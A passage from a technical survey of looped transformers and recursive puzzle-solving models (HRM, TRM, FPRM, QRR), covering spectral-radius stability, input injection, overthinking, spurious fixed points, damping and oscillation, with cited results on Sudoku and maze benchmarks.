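The November version reports that the effect is too weak to guarantee a contraction. A disturbance could grow in a single loop even near a stable fixed point, and some untrained networks did not settle within the allowed number of loops. The spectral radius at the fixed points found was below 1, but it came closer to 1 as the carry approached 1. It was also closer to 1 in wider networks with a large carry.

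### What input injection and normalization contribute

Injection makes the fixed point depend on the input. In models such as Huginn and Parcae, it can also shrink the state through the learned matrix that combines the state with the input. Without injection, the residual stream passes on the old state in full, so A, the matrix that multiplies the old state, is the identity and its spectral radius is exactly 1.

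Blayney and colleagues prove that in wide networks, common random starting weights put the spectral radius below 1. With the standard Xavier initialization, it is about 0.82. It was still below 1 after training in the three retrofitted models, where they measured values between 0.45 and 0.52. In tests on untrained stacks of 12 blocks, all the networks without injection were unstable, while most kinds with injection settled. Injecting the input by plain addition would not provide the shrinking, because the old state would still pass on in full.

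Without injection, a loop that is not a contraction can have several fixed points, but Labovich shows that they are generally isolated, because f(z) = z gives as many equations as unknowns. The input can only determine which of them the loop reaches. Even this is hard to learn, because near an attracting fixed point the input's effect on the final state fades exponentially with each loop. With injection, the fixed point can move smoothly as the input changes.

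Labovich trained small one-layer looped transformers on chess problems, Sudoku and prefix sums, which are running sums along a string of bits. The prefix-sum models were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings. Every configuration without injection scored 0% on the longer strings, while the best models with injection reached the maximum score.

Normalizing the state after each loop also helped. The best models with this outer normalization beat the best ones without it by 13 points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess. In the Sudoku models, it kept the state bounded and also lowered the spectral radius at the fixed point. Labovich calls these conditions necessary but not sufficient, since they apply only near the fixed point and do not ensure that the loop gets there.

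Parcae and the retrofitted Llama settle without outer normalization, while Ouro drifts even with it. Parcae and the retrofitted models need outer normalization less because their injection matrix already shrinks the state. Ouro bounds the state after each loop, but the state can still move within that bound. Ouro's arrangement of normalization was also unstable in the untrained networks, even after Blayney and colleagues added injection.

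### Training with many loops

Looped models can become unstable even at the depth they are trained for. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, trained ordinary looped transformers with different numbers of loops. With 127 million weights, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 67.8 with three loops to 73.0 with six and 78.8 with nine, even though the extra loops used more computation. With 318 million weights, training with nine loops produced no usable model. The researchers observed gradients that oscillated early in training and a state that grew rapidly.

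Their remedy gives every block access to the previous loop's result, which otherwise reaches only the first block. The result serves as the attention query, so it selects information without being added to the residual stream. This allowed stable training with 12 loops.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Residual Scaling of Looped Transformers*, found that the usual way of keeping deep networks stable is too weak for loops. An ordinary network with L blocks commonly multiplies each correction by 1/√L, but a network that repeats the same block L times needs 1/L. As in the residual networks with shared weights, a repeated block can stretch the same direction every time. When L is 64, stretching by a factor of 1 + 1/√L per loop makes that direction about 1,900 times longer by the end, compared with 2.7 times for a factor of 1 + 1/L.

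The smaller scale makes training stable for a preset number of loops, but it does not make the state settle, and neither do the small steps in Chen and colleagues' method.

### When further loops spoil a correct answer

In 2022, Bansal and colleagues studied looped convolutional networks, hoping that a network trained on easy problems could solve harder ones by running for longer. Running longer often made the results worse, a failure known as overthinking. According to Labovich, the group needed input injection to avoid overthinking and also introduced a special training loss to prevent it. The truncated gradients of Huang and colleagues are another change to training that reduces the problem.

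Overthinking, where extra loops reduce accuracy, also occurs in language models. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K at 76.9% with two loops, 75.2% with the four used in training and 58.2% with eight. By contrast, Huginn's accuracy levels off after about eight loops on easy tasks and keeps improving for longer on mathematics and programming.

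To find the cause, the group trained a single looped block to add four-digit numbers, always with four loops. They tried three kinds of normalization in four positions, and only the position had much effect. When the residual stream was not normalized, accuracy held for some loops beyond the fourth, but the state kept growing and accuracy then collapsed. When the stream was normalized, the state stayed bounded but soon settled on wrong answers, as can also happen in small puzzle solvers. These loops had no input injection, which probably explains much of both failures.

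Adding a prelude and a coda hardly helped. Penalizing the fixed-point error, the change between successive loops, also had little effect. Varying the number of loops during training helped most but did not stop the drift.

Yang and colleagues therefore combined varying loop counts with a penalty on the spectral radius, and called the method STARS. Computing the eigenvalues of a Jacobian this large is impossible in practice, so they estimate the radius in three steps:

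1. Draw a random vector v and compute Jv.
2. Rescale the result to length 1, which gives a vector u that leans towards the directions J stretches most.
3. Compute Ju and add its squared length to the training loss.

Repeating the second step many times would normally lead to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. They stop after one round because more rounds made the gradients unreliable, and they argue that the errors average out over many examples. With no rounds, the average penalty would be ‖J‖²/d, the same as in Bai and colleagues' 2021 method.

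On four-digit addition, accuracy then stayed at 100% for every number of loops tested, even though this loop still had no injection. This could fit Labovich's argument, because the model writes its answer one digit at a time and may need only ten attractors for the next digit.

On harder problems, the method only slowed the collapse. The group fine-tuned Ouro with and without the method on 400,000 mathematics problems, and tested accuracy on five sets of problems.

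| Version of Ouro 1.4B | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuned with STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

The accuracy of the model trained with STARS fell by almost nine points between four and eight loops, even though its training included that depth. Its loop counts came from a distribution between 1 and 16, and by its stated settings roughly one training batch in six used more than eight. Running beyond the training range therefore does not fully explain the decline. One epoch of fine-tuning with a very low learning rate may have been too little to change how Ouro's loop behaves. The penalty also applies to intermediate states, where a small spectral radius does not guarantee that the loop will later reach a stable fixed point.

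### What stability costs

Once the state has settled, more loops compute nothing further, so stability limits how many loops are useful. This limit is generally lower when the spectral radius is smaller. The gains in *Parcae* saturate, as one would expect if each loop closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the settled state.

This doesn't mean that a stable loop can only do short calculations. Running sums can be computed by a loop in which each position takes the previous position's value and adds its own input:

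sᵢ → sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ.

For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, starting from zeros, the states are (1, 0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 2, 2) and finally (1, 1, 2, 3), which no longer changes. With 512 inputs, the loop can need 512 passes. An error at one position moves along the sequence without shrinking and disappears only at the end. The spectral radius is still 0, because every error eventually disappears.

A contraction in the ordinary measure of distance could not do this. If each pass had to shrink differences by a tenth, the effect of the first input on the 512th position would be about 10⁻²⁴ of its proper size. Yang and colleagues make the same point in general terms, calling limits on the norm of the Jacobian overly restrictive and preferring to limit the spectral radius. However, their one-round estimate cannot distinguish the spectral radius from the norm. It gives a value close to 1 for the running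 sum, whose spectral radius is 0, so the penalty would discourage a harmless loop.

In experiments so far, making looped models settle has done little harm to performance. Labovich's best prefix-sum models handled strings 16 times longer than those in training. Labovich chose them by their accuracy after 500 loops, so they kept the answer once they reached it. STARS raised Ouro's best accuracy and slowed its decline. The models in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* retained information between loops even with a small carry. They learned a copying task equally well with a carry of 0.5, 0.02 or 0, because the information could pass through the block instead. But when the number of loops varied during training, only the models with a carry of 0.5 learned the task.

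Blayney and colleagues leave open whether stability restricts reasoning. Comparing the finished language models does not answer this, because their training was very different. Ouro drifts and solves about 75% of GSM8K with four loops, while the retrofitted Llama settles and solves 14%. A fairer test would compare Blayney and colleagues' models with different values of ρ on problems that need many dependent steps, with each model run at a depth used in its training.

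## Settling on a wrong answer

A loop can settle on a wrong answer. This happens when it converges to a spurious fixed point, which is an attracting fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer, and running more loops cannot correct the answer. Sudoku is a good place to study this because each puzzle has a single solution, anyone can check it, and networks with a few million weights can learn to find it.

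### Two small puzzle solvers

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a looped network with 27 million weights on 1,000 very hard puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme collection, plus rearranged copies of them. The network, called the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), has two modules, each with four transformer blocks and its own state. The low-level module takes in the puzzle and both states at every step. After two steps, the high-level module updates its state once. Two of these rounds make a segment, and the model runs up to 16 segments. An output layer reads all 81 digits from the high-level state, and a small halting head learns to predict whether they are correct.

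Training compares the answer with the solution after every segment and adjusts the weights immediately. The next segment starts from the state the previous one ended in, but no gradient flows back into earlier segments. Within a segment, the gradient passes only through the last update of each module. This is the one-step gradient used in equilibrium models. Its derivation assumes that the state has reached a fixed point, so a model that has solved a puzzle should leave its state unchanged.

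In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) doubts that HRM reaches a fixed point. HRM makes only four module calls before the two that the gradient passes through. Even with a longer schedule, Wang and colleagues' own plot shows the fixed-point error of the high-level state staying well above zero at every step.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny recursive model (TRM) does not assume that the state has reached a fixed point. A single network of two blocks updates a working state six times and then an answer state once. It runs three of these rounds per segment, and the gradient passes through the whole last round. With 5 million weights, TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM. With the one-step gradient, TRM solved only 56.5%. The same shortcut barely hurt Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's language models, but in those models a solver had first brought the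 state close to a fixed point.

### Correct answers that do not last

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether HRM keeps a correct answer once it reaches one. On the extreme test puzzles, later segments did not change a correct answer. On puzzles made by emptying one row or a single cell of a complete grid, the model kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. It solved some of these within two segments and then changed the correct answer, and it never solved others, even with only one empty cell. These failures can happen because the model writes out all 81 digits and may overwrite the clues.

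Ren and Liu blame the training, which requires every segment to map an extremely hard puzzle straight to its solution. The model therefore gets little practice with nearly solved grids until late in training. To fix this, they added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the hidden digits filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the extreme ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

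The easy puzzles may also have failed because they were unfamiliar. With input injection, every puzzle defines its own map, and the model had not been trained on any puzzle with 80 clues. The filled-in copies would help under either explanation. The correct answers to extreme puzzles did persist, which suggests that the model had learned stability for the kind of puzzle it trained on but not for others.

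Ren and Liu found this late instability in most of the failures on Maze-Hard, which asks for a shortest path through a 30 by 30 maze, even though the test mazes resemble the training ones. But many of these mazes have several shortest paths, and the dataset lists only one as the correct answer. A model that moves from the listed path to an equally short one would also look unstable.

### A flat error and a sudden drop

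HRM's loss, averaged over the test puzzles, falls smoothly from segment to segment, as if each segment refined the answer a little. But Ren and Liu found that on a single puzzle, the loss quickly drops to a fairly low level and stays flat for many segments. Then it either remains there or falls to zero almost at once.

Averaging over many puzzles can hide such jumps. Suppose every unsolved puzzle has a one in five chance of being solved in the next segment. The unsolved share then falls to 80%, 64%, 51% and 41% over four segments, even though no single puzzle improves gradually. The average error would follow the same curve if a loop removed a fifth of the remaining error on each pass.

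Ren and Liu plotted the states along the two directions in which they vary most, and distinguished four kinds of trajectory:

1. In a trivial success, the state reaches the solution within the first few segments.
2. In a non-trivial success, it lingers around one point for many segments, then leaps away and finds the solution immediately.
3. In a trivial failure, it wanders or oscillates and the error stays high.
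4. In a non-trivial failure, it converges to a fixed point with a wrong answer.

For one puzzle of the second kind, they started the model from many points on this plane. They found two attractors, one correct and one false, with a clear boundary between their regions. The model reached the solution in one or two segments when it started nearer the correct attractor, but when it started nearer the false one, it stayed there for many segments or for good.

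The model contains no randomness when it runs, so a state that an attracting fixed point has truly captured can never leave. Whatever holds a state for a while and then releases it must be weaker. One candidate is a place where the map only just fails to have a fixed point, as in

z → z + z² + b.

With b = −0.01, the map has an attracting fixed point at −0.1 and a repelling one at 0.1, and a state that starts at −0.5 settles at −0.1. With b = 0.01, the map has no fixed point. From the same start, the state spends 15 steps within 0.1 of zero, moving by at most 0.02 each time, then speeds up and passes 0.5 at the 27th step. It then runs off to infinity, so the formula can only describe behaviour near a trap. In a run of a dozen steps, the two cases would be hard to tell apart.

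Ren and Liu also looked for an energy function that could explain the false attractor. They counted the surplus digits in every row, column and box, so that a row with three 5s adds 2. The false attractor was a shallow local minimum of this count. Between it and the correct attractor, the count rose slightly and then fell to zero. They consider it premature to say that HRM minimizes this quantity. A local minimum on a plane also may not be one in the full state space, which has tens of thousands of dimensions. The count also doesn't measure whether the grid keeps the original clues. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows a TRM that settled on a grid with no conflicts, which was wrong because the model had changed a clue.

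### Guessing or searching

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. In their view, it settles on the first fixed point it reaches, and more attempts help because some reach the right one. They generated more attempts by relabelling the digits of a puzzle, which keeps its logic but makes it look new to the model, and by running slightly different versions of the model saved at different points in training. They then chose the answer by a vote among the runs that halted. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2% with nine relabelled copies, and to 64.2% with ten saved versions. With the filled-in training puzzles, combining both methods raised accuracy from 59.9% for a single run to 96.9%.

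More attempts also help systematic methods that can get stuck, such as gradient descent on an uneven surface, so this gain cannot settle the question. The attempts were not independent guesses either. If each of ten attempts had an independent 55% chance of success, all ten would fail on about 0.03% of the puzzles. More than a quarter remained unsolved after relabelling, which is too many for the voting alone to explain. Some puzzles are much harder for the model than others, however they are labelled.

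Longer runs are a better test because they should not help a state that sits at a wrong fixed point. Shi and colleagues ran trained TRMs for 6,400 segments instead of 16, each time from a single start, and returned the answer with the highest halting score. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 86.0% to 98.1%, so in most of the early failures the state was not trapped. With a similar budget, one trained TRM still failed on 4,320 puzzles. The state was close to a wrong fixed point in only 239 of these and kept moving irregularly in 4,073. These results support the idea that the loop wanders until it comes near a solution, and they are evidence against wrong fixed points being the main obstacle, at least in TRM.

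The 239 wrong fixed points were robust, however. Shi and colleagues disturbed each state with random noise as large as the state itself and ran the model for another 64 segments. Every run still ended with its original wrong answer. The irregular trajectories were almost as hard to redirect and nearly always returned to the region they had been in. In both groups, noise became much less effective after the first two segments, so the outcome of these failed runs was largely decided early.

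In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) decoded the grid after every segment of one TRM run and found many correct digits from the start. Later segments overwrote correct digits as well as wrong ones, and one cell switched repeatedly between 2 and 6 before the grid became consistent. This is trial and error, which is more than a guess, but a systematic solver would also keep track of which assumptions had failed.

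Shi and colleagues added this missing part from outside the model. Their method enters a tentative digit as if it were a clue, restarts the loop from its usual initial state, and keeps the digits that lead to consistent, confident answers. With a second stage that also rewrites the puzzle in equivalent forms, it solved 99.70% of the test puzzles without retraining. The extra clue changes the map that the loop applies. In one example, the old map had left the wrong state almost unchanged, but under the new map the next update was 22.5% as long as the state. For small models trained on 4 by 4 Sudokus, Shi and colleagues proved that changing the input can make a wrong attracting fixed point merge with a repelling one and vanish, as in the formula when b rises from −0.01 to 0.01.

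### Random starts and many runs

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang and colleagues tried to make correct attractors easier to reach during training. HRM and TRM begin every puzzle from the same state, so training shapes the map mainly along the paths from that state. Huang's team instead drew a random initial state for each training run of a TRM-like model and added a little noise at every step. If two starts lead to different answers for the same puzzle, at least one answer is wrong and adds to the loss.

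At test time, they ran the model from up to 128 random starts and kept the run with the smallest average fixed-point error over its last three segments. The best results come from combining three changes, which the table shows separately.

| Model and test procedure | Sudoku-Extreme | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one start, 16 segments | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Random starts and noise in training, one start, 16 segments | 86.4% | 82.2% |
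| The same, one start, 64 segments | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| The same, 128 starts, 64 segments each | 99.8% | 93.0% |

On Sudoku, the new training accounts for only 1.6 points of the improvement. The rest comes from running the model longer and more often, which takes 512 times as much computation. On mazes, the training matters most. These mazes have only one shortest path each, and Huang and colleagues made the network very small because larger networks solved almost all the mazes. Shi and colleagues' full-sized TRMs solved at least 99.8%, so 93.0% is not the best result for the task.

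If the model were fully path independent, extra starts would not help. The rise from 93.0% to 99.8% means that the answers to at least 6.8% of the Sudokus depend on the start or the noise.

A model can also solve most Sudokus from a single start. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merged TRM's two states into one. Each entry of the new state is a running average of the network's outputs, some over a few steps and some over many, and only those averaged over many steps determine the answer. From one start, this model solved 91.2% of the Sudokus with 16 segments and 96.7% with 64.

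### When a small fixed-point error is a good sign

Choosing the best-converged run only makes sense if convergence says something about correctness. Huang and colleagues derive a condition under which it does. Suppose that near a fixed point z* the loop is a contraction with factor c. Then

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖f(z; x) − z‖ / (1 − c),

so a small fixed-point error means that the state is close to z*. Suppose also that z* decodes to the correct answer. Let m be the lead of the correct digit's score over the runner-up in the most doubtful cell, and let G be the most that such a lead can change per unit of distance. The state z then decodes correctly whenever

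‖f(z; x) − z‖ < (1 − c) m / G.

With m = 2 and G = 4, the fixed-point error must be below 0.05 if c is 0.9, and below 0.005 if c is 0.99. A loop that converges more slowly therefore needs a much smaller fixed-point error before its answer can be trusted.

The condition assumes that z* is correct, which is what we want to find out. Near a spurious fixed point, the same reasoning implies that the model will converge to a wrong answer. A small fixed-point error therefore helps identify correct answers only if runs that reach wrong answers converge less completely than runs that reach correct ones, and that depends on the training.

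The alternative is a majority vote, which works well in different circumstances. If 60% of starts settle on the correct answer and 40% settle equally well on a wrong one, a vote among 128 runs will almost always be right, while the best-converged run may be right or wrong. If only one start in 20 finds the correct attractor and all the others keep moving, 128 starts will almost certainly include a correct run, and we can identify it by its fixed-point error. Huang and colleagues found that the best-converged run could do worse than a vote in an ordinary TRM, but did better after training with random starts and noise. They also show that accuracy rises as fixed-point error falls across different amounts of computation. This is weaker evidence, because longer runs could improve both even if the error did not indicate which individual answers were correct.

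Shi and colleagues used the published code to train Equilibrium Reasoners on six tasks. The last four in the table are logic puzzles about placing lamps or shading cells on a grid. If a checker is available, a puzzle counts as solved when any run found a valid answer; otherwise the model has to choose the answer itself.

| Task | Equilibrium Reasoner with a checker | Without a checker | Ordinary TRM, one run |
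|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 98.8% | 98.8% | 86.0% |
| Maze-Hard | 95.0% | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Light-Up | 91.4% | 80.2% | 99.7% |
| Nurikabe | 77.1% | 57.7% | 83.8% |
| Tapa | 26.7% | 17.4% | 72.8% |
| Heyawake | 31.6% | 18.8% | 86.4% |

When at least one run found a correct answer, the model almost always chose it on Sudoku but missed it on more than a third of the Tapa and Heyawake puzzles. Most failures on Tapa and Heyawake happened because no run found a correct answer, so a better way of choosing would not have prevented them. Shi and colleagues were comparing Equilibrium Reasoners with their own method and may not have found the best settings for each task. Still, the close link between convergence and correctness on Sudoku does not necessarily hold for other puzzles.

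Settling on an answer is an even weaker sign that it is correct when the training data has problems with several valid answers. Huang and colleagues found that longer runs did not help, or slightly hurt, models trained on Maze-Hard, where a maze can have several valid paths, while they improved models trained on mazes with a unique shortest path. The training loss penalizes every valid path except the listed one, so the model cannot develop a single stable attractor that represents a correct answer.

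Models that solve for the fixed point directly can also settle on a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues retrained Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's Attractor Models after correcting an indexing error in the published solver that had made training break down. This error may be why Movahedi and colleagues could not reproduce the original Sudoku result. With a large search budget, the corrected models solved 94.8% of a subset of Sudoku-Extreme. On Maze-Hard, they reached 80.7% with a checker and 53.6% without one, compared with the 93.1% that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad had reported.

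A large fixed-point error doesn't mean the answer is wrong. Shi and colleagues show a TRM that gave a correct Light-Up solution at the end of its run, even though its state was moving in a three-step cycle, by 29% of its length at every step. The output layer maps many different states to the same answer, so the state can keep moving without changing the answer.

The halting head is a more direct sign of correctness than fixed-point error, because it is trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is right. It can in principle reject a spurious fixed point, which fixed-point error alone cannot. In the 6,400-segment runs on Sudoku, choosing the answer with the highest halting score gave 98.1%, compared with 98.2% for a perfect checker. On Tapa the figures were 67.7% and 75.4%. Glass and colleagues also cite an approach that runs several models and takes the answer of whichever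 halts first, which reached 97% on Sudoku-Extreme.

Selecting answers by halting score can also fail when there are too many candidates. On Maze-Hard, TRM's accuracy fell from 91.6% after the usual short run to 85.1% after 6,400 segments. With a checker, accuracy stayed at 91.6%, so the longer runs found no new solutions, and the drop came from wrong paths that the halting head scored above the correct ones.

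## Oscillation and slow convergence

Most of TRM's failures in Shi and colleagues' long runs ended in irregular motion rather than at a wrong fixed point. A loop can also fail to reach its fixed point by regularly swinging back and forth across it or circling it. A model that stops when its state settles will then never stop, and one that stops after a preset number of loops may give different answers at loops 40 and 41. Even when oscillation dies out, it can take hundreds of loops.

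### Why a loop circles, and how damping stops it

A loop swings back and forth when its corrections overshoot. It circles when two parts of the state push each other around. Suppose that near a fixed point two entries of the state deviate by a and b, and one loop changes them to

a → 0.6a − 0.9b, b → 0.9a + 0.6b.

A positive a raises b, and a positive b lowers a. Starting from (1, 0), the deviation becomes (0.6, 0.9), then (−0.45, 1.08), then (−1.24, 0.24), so the state turns about 56 degrees around the fixed point per loop and moves outwards. The eigenvalues are 0.6 ± 0.9i, and the distance from the fixed point grows at each loop by a factor equal to their size, √(0.6² + 0.9²) = 1.08. In a real block, normalization limits this growth, and the state can keep circling at some distance from the fixed point. Circling requires an asymmetric Jacobian, so plain gradient descent, whose Jacobian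 is symmetric, cannot produce it.

Movahedi and colleagues met this problem in their looped puzzle solver, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM). For some inputs, its state stayed in a small region without converging. They explain this by eigenvalues λ of the Jacobian whose real part is below 1 but whose size is at least 1. Their remedy, damping, moves the state only part of the way:

z → ηf(z; x) + (1 − η)z, with η between 0 and 1.

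This is the partial step that Chen and colleagues applied to finished language models. It leaves the fixed points where they are, because mixing a state with itself changes nothing. But each eigenvalue λ becomes

1 + η(λ − 1),

so it moves in a straight line towards 1 as η shrinks. If the real part of λ is below 1, the last stretch of that line lies in the region where eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. The exact condition is

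η < 2(1 − Re λ) / |λ − 1|²,

where Re λ is the real part. The limit is 0.91 for an eigenvalue of −1.2 and 0.82 for the circling pair, so η = 0.5 is small enough for both.

| Eigenvalue | Size | With η = 0.5 | Size | Effect of damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | a growing oscillation dies out almost at once |
| 0.6 ± 0.9i | 1.08 | 0.8 ± 0.45i | 0.92 | an outward spiral turns inward |
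| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.975 | a slow approach takes twice as long |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | the state still moves away |

Damping cannot stabilize a fixed point with a real eigenvalue λ above 1, because the damped eigenvalue, 1 + η(λ − 1), stays above 1 for every positive η. The state moves away from the fixed point in one direction without overshooting, and smaller steps only slow it down. This instability is often desirable. For example, the map q → tanh(2q) has a slope of 2 at zero, and zero separates the regions of its two stored patterns. If damping made zero attracting, the network could no longer recall either pattern from a state near zero.

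The 0.95 in the table reflects a drawback of damping. One η applies to the whole state, so it also slows the parts that were converging smoothly. *Stabilizing Vector Approximate Message Passing with Circuit-Designed Lag-Lead Damping* (2026) describes the same problem in a signal-processing algorithm. Without damping, the algorithm fails to converge because it has eigenvalues such as −0.11 ± 1.17i, but no single damping factor suits both these and its other eigenvalues.

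### A model that halts when it settles

FPRM has two blocks and needs no halting head, because it stops when its fixed-point error falls below 10%. This error is the largest entry of f(z; x) − z divided by the largest entry of f(z; x). If the error has not reached a new low for several loops, the model reduces η slightly (on Sudoku, by 0.3% after ten such loops). The error measures a full, undamped step, so a small η alone cannot make an unconverged state pass this test. A run also ends when η becomes very small or after 35,000 loops, so it can stop without converging.

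Movahedi and colleagues wanted pre-norm blocks, which train better at great depth, without the growth of the state that pre-norm usually allows. They therefore scaled down the old state in two places. Each attention or feed-forward part computes

α₁z + β₁F(Norm(z)),

and between loops the model mixes in the input as α₂z + β₂x. Training starts with α₁ = 0.75 and α₂ = 0.25. Two blocks contain four such parts, so only 0.25 × 0.75⁴, or about 8%, of the old state carries over directly from one loop to the next. Without this scaling, the pre-norm model diverged on Sudoku. With it, accuracy averaged 86.2% over three runs, compared with 81.5% for a post-norm version without scaling. The scaling bounds the state but does not guarantee that it settles, so the model still needs damping.

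FPRM's 94.2% on Sudoku-Extreme is a best case. Three runs with damping in both training and use averaged 90.3%, and three runs without any damping averaged 87.2%. Adding damping only after training lowered the average to 83.8%. Results within each group varied by a few points, so the benefit of damping is uncertain, but it clearly doesn't help every model that has already been trained. The eigenvalue condition applies only near a fixed point, so it does not ensure that a damped run reaches the same fixed point as an undamped one.

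On other puzzles, FPRM had a smaller lead over TRM or fell behind it. It solved 87.0% of the Maze-Hard puzzles, against a published 85.3% for TRM. On ARC-AGI, where a model has to infer a rule for transforming grids from a few examples, FPRM scored 47.5% to TRM's 44.6% on the first version, but 6.2% to TRM's 7.8% on the harder second version.

Movahedi and colleagues also tested whether FPRM runs longer when a problem needs more steps. Each input was a list of permutations of five objects, and the model had to find the result of applying them in order. It trained on lists of up to 32 permutations. On lists of 128, it was right 98.1% of the time when all the permutations were even and 98.8% when they could be odd or even. It averaged 120 loops in the first case and 140 in the second, about one per permutation.

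Ordinary TRM scored only 45.8% and 39.4% on the longer lists. Most of the gap comes from FPRM's short convolution, which mixes neighbouring positions, rather than from how FPRM halts. Adding such a convolution to TRM raised its scores to 91.4% and 97.2%. Halting at convergence has a clearer advantage when the improved TRM also uses its own halting head, which lowers its score on even permutations to 65.3%. However, FPRM does not find the fastest method, since combining neighbours in pairs would take seven rounds for 128 permutations.

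### One slow mode holds up the rest

FPRM reduces its step only when the error stops improving. An eigenvalue of −0.95 makes the state flip from side to side while the error falls by 5% per loop, so the rule leaves η alone, although half-size steps would turn the eigenvalue into 0.025. The loops needed to shrink a deviation a thousandfold at a rate of r per loop are

log 1000 / (−log r),

which is about 135 at a rate of 0.95 and 19 at 0.7.

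A slow oscillation also delays parts of the state that would settle quickly on their own, as Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, prove. Near a fixed point, they split the deviation into a slow oscillating part u and everything else, e. The part u evolves by itself, but it also pushes on e. In a version with two numbers, one loop might compute

u → −0.95u, e → 0.7e + 0.1u.

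If e and u both start at 1, e on its own would shrink to 0.0008 in 20 loops. With u pushing on it, the size of e is still 0.021 after 20 loops, and it takes about 80 loops to stay below 0.001. In the long run, e shrinks by the same factor as u, 0.95 per loop, however weak the push. It never settles if u doesn't die out. The same algebra applies to any slow part that pushes on faster ones, whether or not the slow part oscillates.

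To test this in trained networks, Park and Rusch used FPRM and HRM. For each problem, they proceeded in four steps:

1. They located a fixed point that decoded to the correct answer, using a numerical solver.
2. From the Jacobian there, they identified the slowest oscillating part.
3. They ran the model normally until its state was close to the fixed point, then kept, halved or removed this part once, leaving the rest of the state as it was.
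4. They let the original model continue without further changes.

The Jacobian closely predicted how the rest of the state would respond and how many loops removing the slow part would save. The decoded answer stayed the same. In a related calculation that factored out the slow part's effect, the median settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer passes in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. The slow oscillation therefore delays settling, but most of the settling time remains without it. The next-slowest part was usually only a little faster. Park and Rusch kept only fixed points where the slowest part oscillates, so the experiment doesn't show how often a non-oscillating slow part causes the delay.

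The slowest-converging part of FPRM's state typically turns by almost exactly 180 degrees per loop, while HRM's turns by only about 4 degrees per step, so a full circle takes some 90 steps. Damping suits only FPRM's kind of oscillation. If part of the state shrinks by a factor of 0.98 per step while turning by 3.9 degrees, halving the step size changes the factor to 0.989, and a thousandfold reduction takes 650 steps instead of 340.

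### Removing the oscillation, or ignoring it

Park and Rusch then tested whether FPRM needs its flipping motion. They estimated the direction of the flips from recent updates and halved the component of every later update along that direction. When they started doing this before the model's answer had stabilized, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. Reducing the updates by a similar amount along a direction without oscillation lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Halving the component only after the answer had stabilized did not change accuracy.

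Suppressing the flips early does harm, which suggests that they contribute something while the model is still solving the puzzle. The evidence is thin, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.6 to 13.1 points and overlaps the control's interval. The state may also be far from any fixed point early in a run, so these flips are not necessarily the same motion as the slow mode near the solution.

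Park and Rusch therefore left the oscillations in place and designed a model whose output does not depend on one kind of motion. Their Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR) groups the entries of each token's state into pairs and treats each pair as a complex number. Multiplying all of a token's complex numbers by the same factor of magnitude 1 rotates them by the same angle. The block is built so that rotating a token's state before a loop has the same effect as rotating it afterwards, and the rotation does not change the output layer's result. QRR computes its fixed-point error only after rotating the new state to match the old one as closely as possible.

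Suppose a token's state is a single complex number that goes from 2 to 2i to −2. The raw state moves by 2.83 at every loop and never settles, but if each new state is rotated back by a quarter turn before it is compared with the previous one, the change is zero. With several complex numbers per token, the angles between them carry information, so motion that alters those angles still counts as change.

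| | FPRM | QRR |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, accuracy | 91.5% | 97.9% |
| Sudoku-Extreme, median loops before halting | 122 | 27 |
| Sudoku-Extreme, wrong answers among halted runs | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Sudoku-Extreme, median running time | 5.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Maze-Hard, accuracy | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Mazes with a unique shortest path, accuracy | 94.7% | 97.0% |
| Mazes with a unique shortest path, median loops before halting | 36 | 42 |

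On Sudoku, QRR halts much earlier than FPRM and is almost always right when it does. FPRM sometimes halts with a wrong answer, which is what a spurious fixed point would cause. On mazes, QRR is no faster. The symmetry does not account for all of the improvement, because QRR also carries momentum from loop to loop, and without it Sudoku accuracy fell to 87.8%. When all tokens had to share a single rotation, accuracy was 91.3%, but the model never halted.

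The mathematics guarantees only that the common rotation cannot disturb the rest of the state, so QRR could still have developed another slow oscillation. It does retain some oscillating parts, but none dominates. Factoring out its slowest part reduced its settling time only from 138 to 130 layer passes. Why training produced this faster behaviour is an open question, since Park and Rusch do not claim that the rotations correspond to the slow modes of FPRM or HRM.

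### The same design can lose stability in different ways

Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, studied a task so simple that every network mastered it. The network has to decide whether a single input number, h, is positive or negative. In some trials, the number disappears partway through, so the network has to remember its decision. It can do this with two attracting fixed points, one for each answer. Kim examined what happens to the fixed point for the wrong answer as the evidence against it grows.

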